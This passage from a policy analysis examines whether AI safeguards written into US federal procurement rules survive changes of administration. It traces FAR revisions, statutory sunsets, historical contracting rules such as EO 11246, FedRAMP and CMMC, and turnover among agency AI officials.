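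Deviations are less useful to an agency that disagrees with the White House. Under the FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), the proposed rule that covers Part 1, an agency would generally need the council's approval for a class deviation. The council would have five business days to decide, or 24 hours if the request was urgent, and the agency could proceed if the council did not respond in time. But the council includes the White House's procurement chief, so an agency that sought a deviation to keep an AI safeguard the president had come to oppose would probably be refused quickly.

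#### The expiry rule

Executive Order 14275 also directed officials to "consider" amending the FAR so that any provision not required by statute would expire after four years unless the council renewed it, and to consider the same limit for new provisions. Early summaries made this sound settled. Conventus Law's *What You Need to Know*, on the first model text, said that non-statutory provisions "will expire" after four years unless renewed.

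In June 2026, the council proposed a much milder process. It would periodically ask the public which provisions to remove, and each provision would stay in force until a rulemaking removed it. OMB (2026) describes the process as a comprehensive review at least every four years.

Safeguards are much more durable under periodic review than they would have been under automatic expiry, because they stay in place if nobody acts. Under automatic expiry, a hostile administration could have eliminated a safeguard by doing nothing. The proposed review also exempts provisions that an executive order explicitly requires, so a president could shield a safeguard from review for as long as the order stood.

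Two other parts of the overhaul are less favourable. The council moved requirements it considered beneficial but not essential into guidance, including a handbook called the FAR Companion. It argues that officials tend to apply detailed rules too broadly, which burdens both sides, and that guidance lets contracting officers use their judgement. The provisions it moved are no longer binding, and the council can change them without a rulemaking. It could easily do the same to an AI safeguard that no statute requires.

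The other change affects contracts already signed. Under the proposal, a clause stays in effect until the parties modify the contract, unless it has its own expiry date or the council announces that it is no longer enforceable. The council could make that announcement if it decided that not enforcing the clause would be "advantageous to contractors". Almost any safeguard that costs a vendor money would meet that test. In its commentary, the council says it would do this through rulemaking, but the proposed rule's text requires only a notice in the Federal Register. If the text governs, a single notice could make a FAR clause unenforceable in every existing contract without changing its wording.

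### Why OMB had to replace the memoranda

OMB can easily rescind its memoranda but, as the events of 2025 showed, it is harder for OMB not to replace them. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires guidance on agencies' use of AI, and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires guidance on AI contracts.

Congress said little about how strict the guidance should be. For contracts, the 2022 act, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 40*, directed OMB to develop "an initial means" of ensuring that they:

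- align with OMB's guidance on using AI
- address privacy, civil rights and civil liberties
- address the ownership and security of government data
- include considerations for securing training data, algorithms and other components against misuse or tampering

OMB can add other issues it considers relevant to protecting privacy and government data. The item on securing components is the closest Congress came to a safety requirement for frontier models. Nothing on the list mentions testing for dangerous capabilities or reporting incidents.

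The list helps explain which terms survived in 2025. OMB kept terms on data ownership and use, which had a clear basis in the act. OMB's *M-24-18* (2024) was based on both the act and Executive Order 14110, and its terms on red-teaming and harmful output probably owed more to the order, which President Trump had revoked. But the list doesn't explain every change. OMB dropped the duty to obtain vendors' discrimination tests, even though civil rights are on the list, and broadened testing rights, which are not. The statute keeps OMB from neglecting a listed topic completely, but OMB can still drop any particular term.

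It is also weakly enforced. OMB's contract guidance, M-24-18, was due on 23 December 2023 and came nine months late. The subsection contains no penalty for delay, only a duty to brief congressional committees. Outsiders who sued over missing guidance would first have to show that its absence had harmed them.

These duties also expire, and the one on contracts will do so soon.

| OMB's duty | Source | Updates | Ends |
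|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on agencies' use of AI | AI in Government Act | Every two years | About March 2036, counting from M-24-10 |
| Guidance on AI contracts | Advancing American AI Act | At least every two years | 23 December 2027 |
| Making agencies keep inventories of AI uses | Advancing American AI Act | Continuous | By about February 2028 |
| AI training for buying staff | AI Training Act | At least every two years | 17 October 2032 |

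The date in the first row comes from the act's update clause (reproduced by Syfert), which requires updates every two years for ten years after the first is due. The last row comes from the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2022). The training it requires must cover the risks of AI, including discrimination and threats to privacy, but the act excludes the Defense Department.

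OMB's next update to the contract guidance is due by 23 December 2026, counting from the act's deadlines, or by April 2027, counting from M-25-22. It may be the last that Congress requires. OMB's duty to update the guidance ends almost 13 months before the next president takes office in January 2029. Unless Congress renews that duty, the next administration will be able to rescind M-25-22 without replacing it. The AI in Government Act will still require guidance that deals with acquisition in general terms, but it doesn't prescribe what contracts should contain.

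M-25-22 will not lapse automatically when the duty expires. In its response to comments on the draft of M-24-10, OMB (2024) explained that the recent AI statutes add to its longstanding authority to set binding policy on federal information technology. That older authority lets OMB keep or strengthen the contract rules after 2027 but doesn't require it to have any.

### Attempts to write the duties into law

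A statute could fix both weaknesses by specifying the safeguards and leaving out the expiry date. The most direct attempt so far was the PREPARED for AI Act, which Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis introduced in 2024. It would have required agencies to evaluate the risks of AI and address the results in their buying process. It would also have directed the FAR Council to update the FAR to match.

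The U.S. Congress' *PREPARED for AI Act*, one version of the bill in the AGORA database, would have given the council a year to update the FAR. The U.S. Senate's *S 4495 Peters Substitute As Modified* would have allowed 15 months. Both required updates only "as needed", which would have left the council considerable room to decide that little was needed. The bill would still have made the safeguards much harder to remove, because a new administration could not have dropped the risk evaluations by memorandum, and changing the FAR text would normally have taken a rulemaking. A Senate committee approved the bill, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

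Later proposals deal less directly with contracts. The *American Leadership in AI Act*, a House bill from April 2026, has sections on agency AI officers and OMB guidance, according to the contents list at Bill Sponsor. The same part of the bill ends with a section headed "Sunset", so those provisions may be temporary too. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a bipartisan discussion draft that calls for accountability in government AI adoption. FedScoop reported that they wanted comments before introducing it.

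Legislators have reason to set expiry dates, because AI changes quickly and a testing method fixed in law in 2022 might have been useless by 2026. But Congress could have required regular updates while keeping the duty itself in force. Instead, the AI purchasing laws it has passed let the duty expire along with the details, so supporters of these safeguards will have to persuade Congress to renew them every five or ten years.

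### One term through a five-year contract

M-25-22 calls for contracts to "permanently prohibit" training commercial models on non-public government data unless the agency consents, so this ban is a good term to trace through a contract.

Suppose an agency buys a chatbot in March 2027 on a one-year contract with four option years, and the next administration rescinds M-25-22 without replacing it. The dates below are hypothetical, except the date when OMB's statutory duty expires.

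| Date | What happens | Effect on the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The agency signs the contract, including the ban | The vendor has a legal duty |
| 23 December 2027 | OMB's statutory duty on AI contracts expires | None |
| 1 March 2028 | The agency exercises its first option | The ban continues |
| 1 March 2029 | The agency exercises its second option | The ban continues |
| 3 April 2029 | OMB rescinds M-25-22 | The vendor's duty continues, but OMB no longer requires the agency to seek such terms |
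| 1 March 2030 | The agency exercises its third option | The ban continues unless both sides agree to drop it |
| 1 March 2031 | The agency exercises its fourth option | The same |
| 29 February 2032 | The contract ends | A new contract includes the ban only if someone asks for it |

The ban outlasts the memorandum by almost three years without anyone having to defend it. The government normally exercises an option on the contract's existing terms, so the clause carries over by default. If the agency had signed just before the rescission, the ban could have outlasted the memorandum by nearly five years.

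The clause's protection could also end much sooner. The easiest way would be for the agency to consent to training, which the clause allows. The vendor could then use the data, even though the clause's text would not change. The parties could also delete the clause by modifying the contract. The vendor would have good reason to agree and might offer a discount in return for the data.

Adding a safeguard to an existing contract is harder than removing one. Under the proposed FAR text, a contracting officer who wants to add a new FAR rule to an existing contract must provide "appropriate consideration", meaning something of value in return. A vendor can demand a higher price before accepting a new restriction, but it would rarely object to losing one. Contracts therefore protect safeguards better against neglect than against an administration that wants to remove them.

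The ban might also fail in practice without any change to the contract. An agency usually can't see what a vendor trains on, so without audit rights it may have to rely on the vendor's word. If government data did end up in a trained model, its influence would be difficult to remove, and deleting the original files would not remove it.

The word "permanently" matters most after the contract ends in February 2032. If the contracting officer included a sentence in 2027 saying that the clause outlives the contract, the vendor still may not train on anything the agency entered during those five years, whatever the next contract permits. Without that sentence, the vendor could argue that its duty ended with the contract.

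An administration that wanted to end the ban across the government would have to reopen many separate contracts or wait for them to expire. It could move faster with purchases through GSA's Schedule, because GSA can send the same modification to all its Schedule vendors at once.

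## How earlier purchasing rules fared when governments changed

Presidents have long used federal contracts to pursue aims that Congress had not enacted, from racial equality to software security. How later presidents treated those rules is the best evidence on the first premise, that purchasing rules outlast changes of government. Most rules backed by a statute are still in force. Those that depended on an executive order or an OMB memorandum lasted, sometimes for decades, until a president decided to end them.

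The table lists eight purchasing rules and, for comparison, four regulations. It counts changes of party in the White House, because presidents rarely reverse a predecessor from their own party.

| Rule | Legal form | Began | Changes of party outlasted | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity by contractors | Executive Order 11246 | 1965 | Eight | Revoked January 2025 |
| $15 minimum wage for contractors' staff | Executive Order 14026 | 2021 | None | Revoked March 2025 |
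| Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces | Executive order, then a FAR rule | 2014 | None | Annulled March 2017 |
| Secure-software attestation | OMB memorandum M-22-18 | 2022 | One, by a year | Rescinded January 2026 |
| Security controls for defence contractors | Clause in the Pentagon's FAR supplement | 2016 | Three | In force |
| Outside checks on those controls (CMMC) | Pentagon regulations, under a broad statute | 2020 | Two | Suspended July 2026 |
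| FedRAMP cloud authorisation | OMB memorandum, then a statute | 2011 | Three | In force; statute expires December 2027 |
| Ban on certain Chinese equipment | Statute (section 889) | 2018 | Two | In force |
| *Regulation:* Title VII on job discrimination | Statute | 1964 | Nine | In force |
| *Regulation:* reporting by AI developers | Executive Order 14110 | 2023 | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| *Regulation:* California's SB 53 | State statute | 2025 | None yet | In force |
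| *Regulation:* New York's RAISE Act | State statute | 2025 | None yet | Due to take effect January 2027 |

### The equal opportunity order and Title VII

President Johnson signed Executive Order 11246 in September 1965. It barred federal contractors from discriminating in employment and required them to actively recruit minorities and, later, women. Constangy's *President Trump rescinds Executive Order 11246* explains that contractors had to draw up annual affirmative action plans to measure their progress. The Labor Department audited contractors and could bar offenders from future contracts. In 2024 it recovered $12.1 million over alleged discrimination, according to Mondaq's *LBJ's Executive Order 11246 Revoked*.

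The order outlasted eight changes of party in the White House, and presidents from both parties amended it. During that time, it came closest to being replaced in 1985, when officials under President Reagan drafted a new order that would have weakened the existing order's numerical hiring goals. The cabinet was divided, and the National Association of Manufacturers wanted to keep the existing order. Reagan never signed the replacement.

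President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246 on 21 January 2025, his second day back in office, ending a duty that had lasted 59 years. He presented the revocation partly as a way to streamline federal contracting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246* (2025). Contractors could keep following the old rules for 90 days (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Revoking Equal Employment Opportunity*), but the Labor Department had to stop enforcing affirmative action at once.

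Congress had banned job discrimination a year before Johnson's order, in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VII covers employers with at least 15 staff, whether or not they sell to the government. The order and the statute banned much the same discrimination, so they allow an unusually close comparison between a purchasing rule and a regulation.

Title VII is still in force. President Trump couldn't revoke it, but in April 2025 he told agencies to give low priority to cases about policies that disadvantage a group without any intent to discriminate. Workers can still bring those cases themselves because Title VII lets individuals sue. The contractor order relied on the Labor Department for enforcement, so no one else could enforce it when the department stopped.

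Two other purchasing rules survived January 2025 because Congress had enacted them, which suggests that procurement is not inherently less durable than regulation. The Rehabilitation Act of 1973 and a 1974 act on veterans require federal contractors to take affirmative action for people with disabilities and for certain veterans. The same Labor Department office enforces these duties, and they reach companies through the same kind of contract clause.

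The comparison is imperfect because affirmative action for veterans has far fewer opponents than affirmative action by race or sex. The statutes also protect the basic duty better than its details. In July 2025 the Labor Department proposed dropping its goal that people with disabilities make up 7% of a contractor's workforce, a figure set by the department rather than Congress. Still, the president could end the contractor duty that depended on an executive order but not the two that Congress had enacted.

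### Rules that a new president ended

The table simplifies the history of the contractor minimum wage. In 2014 President Obama set a floor of $10.10 an hour, rising with inflation. President Trump kept it throughout his first term, exempting only seasonal recreation businesses on federal land. In 2021 President Biden ordered a floor of $15, which inflation adjustments had raised to $17.75 by 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's order in March 2025 but left Obama's in place, with a floor of $13.30.

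The $15 wage was probably revoked because it was a prominent Democratic policy and rested only on an executive order. It is less clear why the 2014 order survived. It cost contractors less and attracted less attention, which would fit the argument that less visible purchasing rules last longer. Two older statutes, the Davis-Bacon Act of 1931 and the Service Contract Act of 1965, still require many contractors to pay prevailing local wages.

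The Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces rule barely operated. President Obama ordered it in 2014, and the FAR Council issued it in August 2016. Companies bidding for contracts above $500,000 would have had to disclose violations of 14 labour laws from the previous three years. A court blocked most of the rule in October 2016, the day before it was due to take effect. Congress then annulled it under the Congressional Review Act, and President Trump signed the resolution on 27 March 2017.

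The Senate voted 49 to 48, almost entirely along party lines, to annul the 2016 rule, which business groups had called a blacklisting rule. Although the rule had gone through full FAR rulemaking, Congress could cancel it quickly because it was so recent. The Clinton administration had put a similar rule into the FAR in its last weeks, and the Bush administration removed it within a year. President Biden did not revive the 2016 rule, and the annulment would have barred him from reissuing it in much the same form.

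The secure-software attestation lasted longer into a new administration and is the closest of these cases to the AI memoranda. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements* (2026) traces it to a cybersecurity order that President Biden signed in 2021. NIST, the federal standards agency, wrote a framework for secure software development. OMB then told agencies, in memoranda M-22-18 (2022) and M-23-16 (2023), to obtain a statement from each software vendor that it followed NIST's guidance. The White House approved a standard form for the statement in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

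The Biden administration also planned to write the process into the FAR. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) recounts that President Trump withdrew that plan in 2025, and that many in industry took this as a sign that he disfavoured the form. OMB rescinded both memoranda on 23 January 2026. Its director, Russell Vought, called the process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). He also objected that it neglected insecure hardware and kept agencies from tailoring requirements to their needs.

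OMB rescinded the software attestation requirement in four paragraphs, as Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) notes. Agencies may still use the form, so the practice may partly continue even though it is no longer required. OMB took a year to rescind this requirement but only ten weeks to replace the AI memoranda, which the president had singled out in his first week. The difference is some evidence that less visible purchasing rules last longer, though a year is still a short time for a safeguard meant to outlast a presidency.

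### Programmes that lasted, and in what condition

The ban on Chinese equipment is the most secure rule on the list. Section 889 of the annual defence act for 2019 bars agencies from buying certain telecommunications and video equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies. Since August 2020 it has also barred agencies from contracting with companies that use the equipment, even if they use it only for work unrelated to the government. The FAR Council expected compliance to cost billions of dollars.

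President Trump signed the ban in 2018, President Biden kept it, and it remains in force in Trump's second term. Both parties regard Huawei as a security threat, and the law has no expiry date. The FAR Council can reword the clause as it rewrites the rulebook but cannot drop the prohibition.

FedRAMP lasted 11 years without a statute of its own. The Obama administration created it in 2011 to give cloud services a security assessment that any agency could reuse, and President Trump kept it in his first term. *House passes FedRAMP bill designed to address concerns from Senate lawmakers* (Friedman, 2022) reports that the bill to write the program into law had a Democratic and a Republican sponsor. The bill became law in December 2022 as part of the annual defence act.

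FedRAMP's written rules have changed a good deal. A Biden-era OMB memorandum of July 2024, M-24-15, replaced all of the previous policy, according to FedRAMP's *Timeline*. In March 2025 the second Trump administration began a redesign based on automated checks, but FedRAMP (2026) described its January 2026 changes as completing the modernisation that the 2022 act and the Biden memorandum called for. The aim and practice of assessing a service once for many agencies have survived, although little of the original text has.

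FedRAMP is Tillipman's example of a framework that outlasts administrations, and it fits. But it is a favourable case because it also benefits vendors, who can use one assessment to sell to many agencies. Most AI safeguards would only add to vendors' costs, so vendors would have less reason to defend them.

The programme's statute is also temporary. The act repeals its own provisions five years after enactment, which the U.S. Code notes on govinfo date to 23 December 2022, so they expire on 23 December 2027. MeriTalk has reported the expiry as the end of fiscal year 2027, nearly three months earlier, but the statute governs. OMB's duty to issue guidance on AI contracts also ends on 23 December 2027, because it comes from the same defence act.

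Congress often extends expiring laws at the last minute. In September 2026 the House passed a stopgap bill that moved the expiry of a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information from 30 September to 11 December (Defense One, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). If Congress lets the FedRAMP act lapse, OMB could probably run the programme by memorandum again, but a later administration could then end it by memorandum too.

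The Pentagon's cybersecurity rules for contractors have two layers, which fared differently. One is a contract clause that since 2016 has required companies holding sensitive unclassified information to implement 110 security controls, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The clause has remained in force through three changes of party in the White House.

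Compliance has been much poorer. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2019 that contractors did not consistently implement the controls. A 2022 review found all ten research contractors it examined in violation, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. For years the government had largely relied on contractors to report their own compliance.

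The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was meant to fix this. Congress called for a framework in the defence authorisation act for 2020, and the first Trump administration designed one that included outside assessments. Small companies objected to the cost. In 2021 the Biden administration announced a simpler version, which became final in 2024. The second Trump administration wrote it into the Pentagon's contracting rules in September 2025, and the first phase began that November, based on self-assessment. Independent assessors were to start checking many contractors a year later.

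On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended that second phase. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, called the programme "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the supplier base quickly (Ramish and Prince, 2026, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*). The Small Business Administration estimated the total cost for a small company at up to about $594,000. The Pentagon's own estimate for an initial outside assessment was about $102,000, but this assumed the company already had the 110 controls in place. Assessors were also in short supply, with only 633 certified by late 2025.

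The larger estimate includes much of the cost of meeting standards that have been compulsory for years. When the Pentagon asked contractors for their views, many respondents complained about software licences, specialised systems and documentation, according to a news report summarised in Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*. Some did object to the cost of outside assessment.

The suspension also applied to contracts already signed. The Pentagon told contracting officers to remove the outside-assessment terms before exercising the next option or at the next routine modification, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). Having the requirement in a signed contract did little to preserve it. A Lawfare commentary argues that the Pentagon had to give public notice and take comments before suspending the rule, so a court might still disagree with how it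 acted.

In October 2026 the Pentagon's task force discussed a narrower restart, but the department had not approved one. Researchers at CSIS expect certification to return in some form. For now, the duty to protect information remains, without independent checking. The checking stopped 18 months into a presidential term, under the president whose first administration had designed the programme, which shows that a safeguard can fail without a change of government.

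### AI regulation over the same years

The short history of AI regulation shows much the same difference between orders and statutes. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies training the most powerful models to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of red-team tests. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

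This duty ended a day before the contractor equal opportunity order did. Rules that only a president's order supported fared about the same whether they were regulations or purchasing conditions.

A president can't revoke state laws. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

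Federal politicians have tried several times to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told other agencies to look for ways to displace them. The privacy group EPIC has contested every such move since and maintains that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

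The discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would override state laws on AI development for three years, probably including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

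Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reports that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law in late October 2026, and treats a court fight over Colorado's AI law as the test case for the states. Unlike the reporting duty, the two frontier laws have so far survived a hostile federal government. But both are very new, and neither has yet been through a change of governor. California's will in January 2027, when term limits force Gavin Newsom out.

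The usual argument for putting AI safeguards in procurement rules compares those rules with federal regulations, which attract more attention. Comparing them with state statutes complicates the case. State statutes also attract attention, but opponents in Washington need a court victory or an act of Congress to remove one, while the OMB director can rescind a memorandum with a signature.

### Statutes, party support and money already spent

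Some purchasing rules may last because a statute requires them, because both parties support them, or because vendors have already paid to comply. The table applies these three explanations to each of the eight rules. Some entries, especially those on party support, are judgement calls.

| Purchasing rule | Statute required it? | Support in both parties? | Vendors had paid to comply? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
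| Equal opportunity order | No | For decades, but not by 2025 | Yes | Ended |
| $15 contractor wage | No | No | Yes | Ended |
| Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces | No | No | Barely | Ended |
| Software attestation | No | Unclear | Yes | Ended; form now optional |
| Defence security controls | In part | Yes | Some; many fell short | Lasted |
| CMMC outside checks | Only a framework | At first | Some | Suspended |
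| FedRAMP | From 2022 | Yes | Yes | Lasted |
| Chinese equipment ban | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lasted |

Companies' past spending on compliance explains the least about why some rules survived. In theory, companies that have paid to comply with a rule will defend it, because removing it would help competitors that haven't. This may have helped save the equal opportunity order in 1985. But the order was revoked in a day in 2025, after contractors had invested in compliance for another 40 years.

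The software attestation suggests one reason why companies may not fight for a rule, which is that it costs good companies little and they lose little when it goes. Steve Lipner, who heads the software industry group SAFECode, wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that his group had not found the attestation especially burdensome, because companies with mature security programmes would almost certainly meet the requirements anyway. Companies that still face the main cost have much more reason to lobby. More than half of those who answered the Pentagon's request for views on CMMC supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), though they were not a representative sample of contractors.

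Spending may do more than a legal duty to preserve a practice. *A CMMC Pause Deep‑Dive Review with Brett Cox*, a Summit 7 podcast with a guest from Boeing, argues for getting certified despite the government's pause because certification reassures the large contractors that buy from smaller ones and can reduce exposure under the False Claims Act. Summit 7 sells compliance services, so it has an interest in that advice. But large contractors were already demanding the higher level of certification from suppliers that didn't strictly need it, and the pause doesn't oblige them to stop.

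The effect of statutory backing is harder to separate from that of support in both parties, because Congress tends to pass statutes that both parties support. FedRAMP before 2022 and the equal opportunity order for most of its existence had no statute requiring them, but each lasted while presidents of both parties accepted it. When the equal opportunity order lost that acceptance, nothing else protected it, whereas the contractor duties towards veterans and people with disabilities survived at the same moment with statutory protection.

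The second Trump administration replaced M-24-18, the 2024 OMB memorandum on buying AI, within months, but a year after taking office it was still carrying out M-24-15, the 2024 memorandum on the cloud authorisation programme FedRAMP. Both memoranda came from the Biden White House, and Congress had called for guidance on both subjects, so neither factor explains the different outcomes. The most likely reason is that AI policy had become a dispute between the parties and cloud authorisation had not.

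Bipartisan support therefore seems enough to keep a purchasing rule in place while that support lasts. A statute matters most after the support ends, and it then protects only what its text requires. For example, Congress asked the Pentagon for a cybersecurity framework, so the Pentagon could suspend outside assessments as long as it kept a framework. A statute would have to name an AI safeguard that one party associates with the other, such as red-teaming for dangerous capabilities or reporting of serious incidents, because a general instruction to address safety would offer it little protection.

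### What the list leaves out

Eight purchasing rules are a small sample, and people remember them because they were controversial or unusually successful, so we can't use their survival rate to estimate how likely a typical purchasing rule is to outlast a change of government. Adding one more case could change the impression they give. President Clinton required new service contractors to offer jobs to the previous contractor's staff. President Bush revoked that rule, Obama restored it, Trump revoked it and Biden restored it. Anyone who began with this rule would think that purchasing conditions change with almost every president.

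The sample provides the weakest evidence for the claim that procurement's supporters most need to establish, that rules survive because few people notice them. Law firms and reporters rarely write about rules that nobody notices, so such rules are unlikely to be in the sample. One example is a 2010 FAR clause, based on a 2009 Obama order, that encourages contractors to ban texting while driving. It was still in the FAR 14 years later, after the presidency had changed parties twice, though no statute required it. There may be hundreds of similar clauses. But this one requires almost nothing of vendors, and an AI safeguard strict enough to matter would be harder to overlook.

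All six of the orders, memoranda and programmes on this list that ended or stopped did so under President Trump. The cases may therefore show more about his use of executive power than about procurement in general, although earlier presidents also reversed each other on the rule about service contractors' staff. A better test would record which of all the contract clauses the FAR Council added over several decades were removed by later administrations, and compare the full set with regulations of the same age, cost and legal form.

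## Whether the officials who apply the rules keep them alive

The second premise of the argument for procurement is that officials keep applying the rules after a change of government. So far, agencies have kept up the most visible routines of appointing chief AI officers, publishing compliance plans and listing their uses of AI. There is much less evidence that they do the work behind these routines, such as testing a system before relying on it.

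### Where a requirement can lapse

In a typical AI purchase, the work divides roughly as follows. The office that wants the system also takes part throughout.

| Stage | Contracting officer | Chief AI officer and technical staff | How a requirement can lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Chooses the type of contract | Judge whether the use is likely to be high-impact | Nobody asks for the safeguard |
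| Market research and solicitation | Surveys vendors and invites offers | Advise on what vendors can supply | An existing contract leaves no room for it |
| Evaluation | Runs the competition | Test proposed systems and check vendors' claims | Nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one |
| Award | Negotiates and signs the terms | Review terms on data, privacy and testing | The vendor's standard terms omit it |
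| Monitoring | Accepts the work or demands corrections | Track performance and enforce the risk rules | Nobody runs the tests or reads the reports |
| Option or renewal | Decides whether to continue | Report how the system performed | The people who knew have left |

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) provides the best federal evidence on these lapses. Auditors studied 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon, DHS, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and GSA. They read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved. They chose the cases for variety, so the results don't show how common each problem is. All the contracts also predate OMB's current rules.

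Some requirements were missing from the start. The Pentagon first funded Maven, its system for finding potential targets in imagery, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability quickly. Officials later found they couldn't hold vendors to weekly deliverables that the contracts didn't specify, and they are now adding performance measures to follow-on contracts. At GSA, a vendor added an unrequested chatbot to maintenance-tracking software. When a vendor adds AI this way, officials may never go through the stages at which they would have written AI terms.

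FEMA, the disaster agency, lost a safeguard when it chose a contract for a generative AI tool to help communities write disaster plans. It couldn't meet its deadlines with a new contract, so it used an existing one, whose terms did not let it require the vendor to carry out testing after the award.

Expertise was short everywhere. Officials working on VA's system for benefits claims told GAO they struggled to write criteria for choosing a vendor because they had too few technical experts. NIST officials added that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist. An agency therefore gains little from a contractual right to test a model if it has nobody to design the test.

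FEMA also bought a system that assesses storm damage from aerial images. Its staff found that the model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling and told the vendor, but they didn't document the problem, so colleagues using the same contract elsewhere had no record of it. FEMA then kept the vendor for another 12 months. It has since retired the system.

### Templates and shared clauses

The hope that procurement will preserve AI safeguards rests partly on career staff reusing standard text, and the same audit shows signs that they do. When GSA built USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several companies' chatbots, its staff reused contract terms that had worked in earlier AI purchases. Maven's officials tightened their terms on data rights with each new contract.

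OMB wanted to spread such terms across the government. In April 2025 it gave GSA 200 days to create an online repository where agencies could share standard clauses and negotiated prices, as MeriTalk reported. A year later, GAO found that the Pentagon, DHS, VA and GSA itself were not ready to contribute, because none of their policies required staff to record what they had learned. VA had retired a suicide-prevention tool in January 2023 without documenting the lessons, even though it was buying other systems for the same purpose. All four agencies agreed to change their policies, and DHS planned to do so by July 2026.

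Officials at every agency in the study said they had to work out on their own how to buy AI and would welcome vetted terms. A shared library of such terms would probably help safeguards last, but old templates also carry their gaps into new contracts. VA's standard AI language was so outdated that staff on the benefits system had to write stronger security terms themselves.

### Turnover among chief AI officers

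The post of chief AI officer survived the change of government, but many of the people who held it did not stay. GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, last updated on 19 October 2026, lists the officer as unknown at six of 25 agencies, including DHS, Justice and Energy, and as acting at seven others. "Unknown" doesn't necessarily mean vacant, but it is a bad sign that a trade publication can't establish who holds the job, because this officer must personally decide on every waiver of the risk rules.

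The "SI" in the title stands for "super intelligence", which President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to use instead of "artificial intelligence". *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the change at the department applies to official titles but not to legal language. The new name shouldn't affect anyone's duties.

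Some of the turnover came well after the change of president. The DHS officer appointed in March 2025 left in August 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission's officer, who had served since 2023, left in July 2026. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer who presented the 2025 memoranda, was due to leave on 31 August, according to FEDmanager's *Federal CIO Ranks See Major Shake-Up*.

Some agencies have also had continuity. The Agriculture Department and GSA have had the same chief AI officers since 2023, and the acting officers at State, VA and NASA all worked for those agencies before President Trump returned to office. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, describes large differences in the job. Some officers are career officials with their own expert staff, while others also have unrelated duties and get little support.

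A White House fact sheet of 7 April 2025, quoted by MeriTalk, also recast these officers as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". The memorandum still makes them responsible for managing risk, but an officer whose superiors measure success by adoption has less reason to delay a popular tool.

Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, see the same shift in the council of chief AI officers. They call the Biden approach "governance-led adoption" and the Trump approach "adoption-led governance", in which risk management supports deployment instead of setting its pace. They compared the careers of 17 Biden-era members and nine current ones, and found that the share who came from government jobs rose from 19% to 89%.

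The policy documents support their argument better than those percentages do. The groups are tiny, and the researchers classified Biden-era members by their previous job but Trump-era members by their current one, which could produce much of the gap. Their list of current members also includes Jonathan Mayer, who, according to GovCIO Media, left the Justice Department in early 2025.

### Fewer buyers and fewer technical staff

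GAO (2026) found that 18 of the 22 agencies it examined lost more than 10% of their staff in 2025. Contracting offices also lost staff. U.S. Medicine reported that VA's acquisition centres had on average 15% fewer contracting officials than a year earlier, and its benefits arm had 20% fewer. The procurement scholars Tillipman and Schooner warned that cuts had left some agencies unable to make basic purchases. They cited the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, where layoffs stopped procurement entirely in February 2025.

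MeriTalk reported that OPM's headcount fell by 35% between December 2024 and March 2026, and that auditors concluded the agency had lost institutional knowledge. According to GAO, 57% of those who left had at least 11 years of federal service, and long-serving staff are the most likely to remember why a clause is in a contract.

Technical offices lost staff too. The Education Department's information office lost more than half its employees, according to the department's inspector general, who had to work out the losses from Microsoft Teams because the department wouldn't supply the data. FedScoop reported that some of the information office's sub-offices were empty.

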